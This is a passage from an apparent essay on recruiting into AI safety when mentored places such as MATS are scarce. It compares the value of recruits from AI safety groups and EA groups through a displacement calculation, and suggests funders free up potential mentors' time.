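The organiser's example assumes that every new recruit can find a place in the field. But when mentored places are limited, as at MATS, a recruit who gets one takes it from someone else, and the field gains only the difference between what the two would contribute.

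That changes which qualities matter in a recruit. In the first row of the table, the AI safety group adds 2.4 people and the EA group adds one. Suppose they all get fellowships, and the people they displace leave the field. If the AI safety group's recruits do work 10% more valuable than what the displaced people would have done, the gain is 2.4 × 5 × 0.1, or 1.2 years. If the EA group's recruit does work 30% more valuable, the gain is 1 × 4 × 0.3, also 1.2 years.

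If places are unlimited, the EA group's recruit would need to do work three times as valuable as that of the other group's recruits for the groups to tie. If places are fixed, an advantage of less than 20% is enough. The claims of Koehler, MacAskill and Rose about the judgement of people from EA therefore matter much more when mentors are scarce, though nobody has yet measured whether that advantage exists.

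The calculation doesn't apply to recruits who create places for others by becoming mentors, managing a team or founding an organisation. Few first-year students in either kind of group will do that soon. An experienced manager or professor might do it within a year, so a funder that has money but too few mentors could pay for teaching relief, assistants or a sabbatical to free that person's time.
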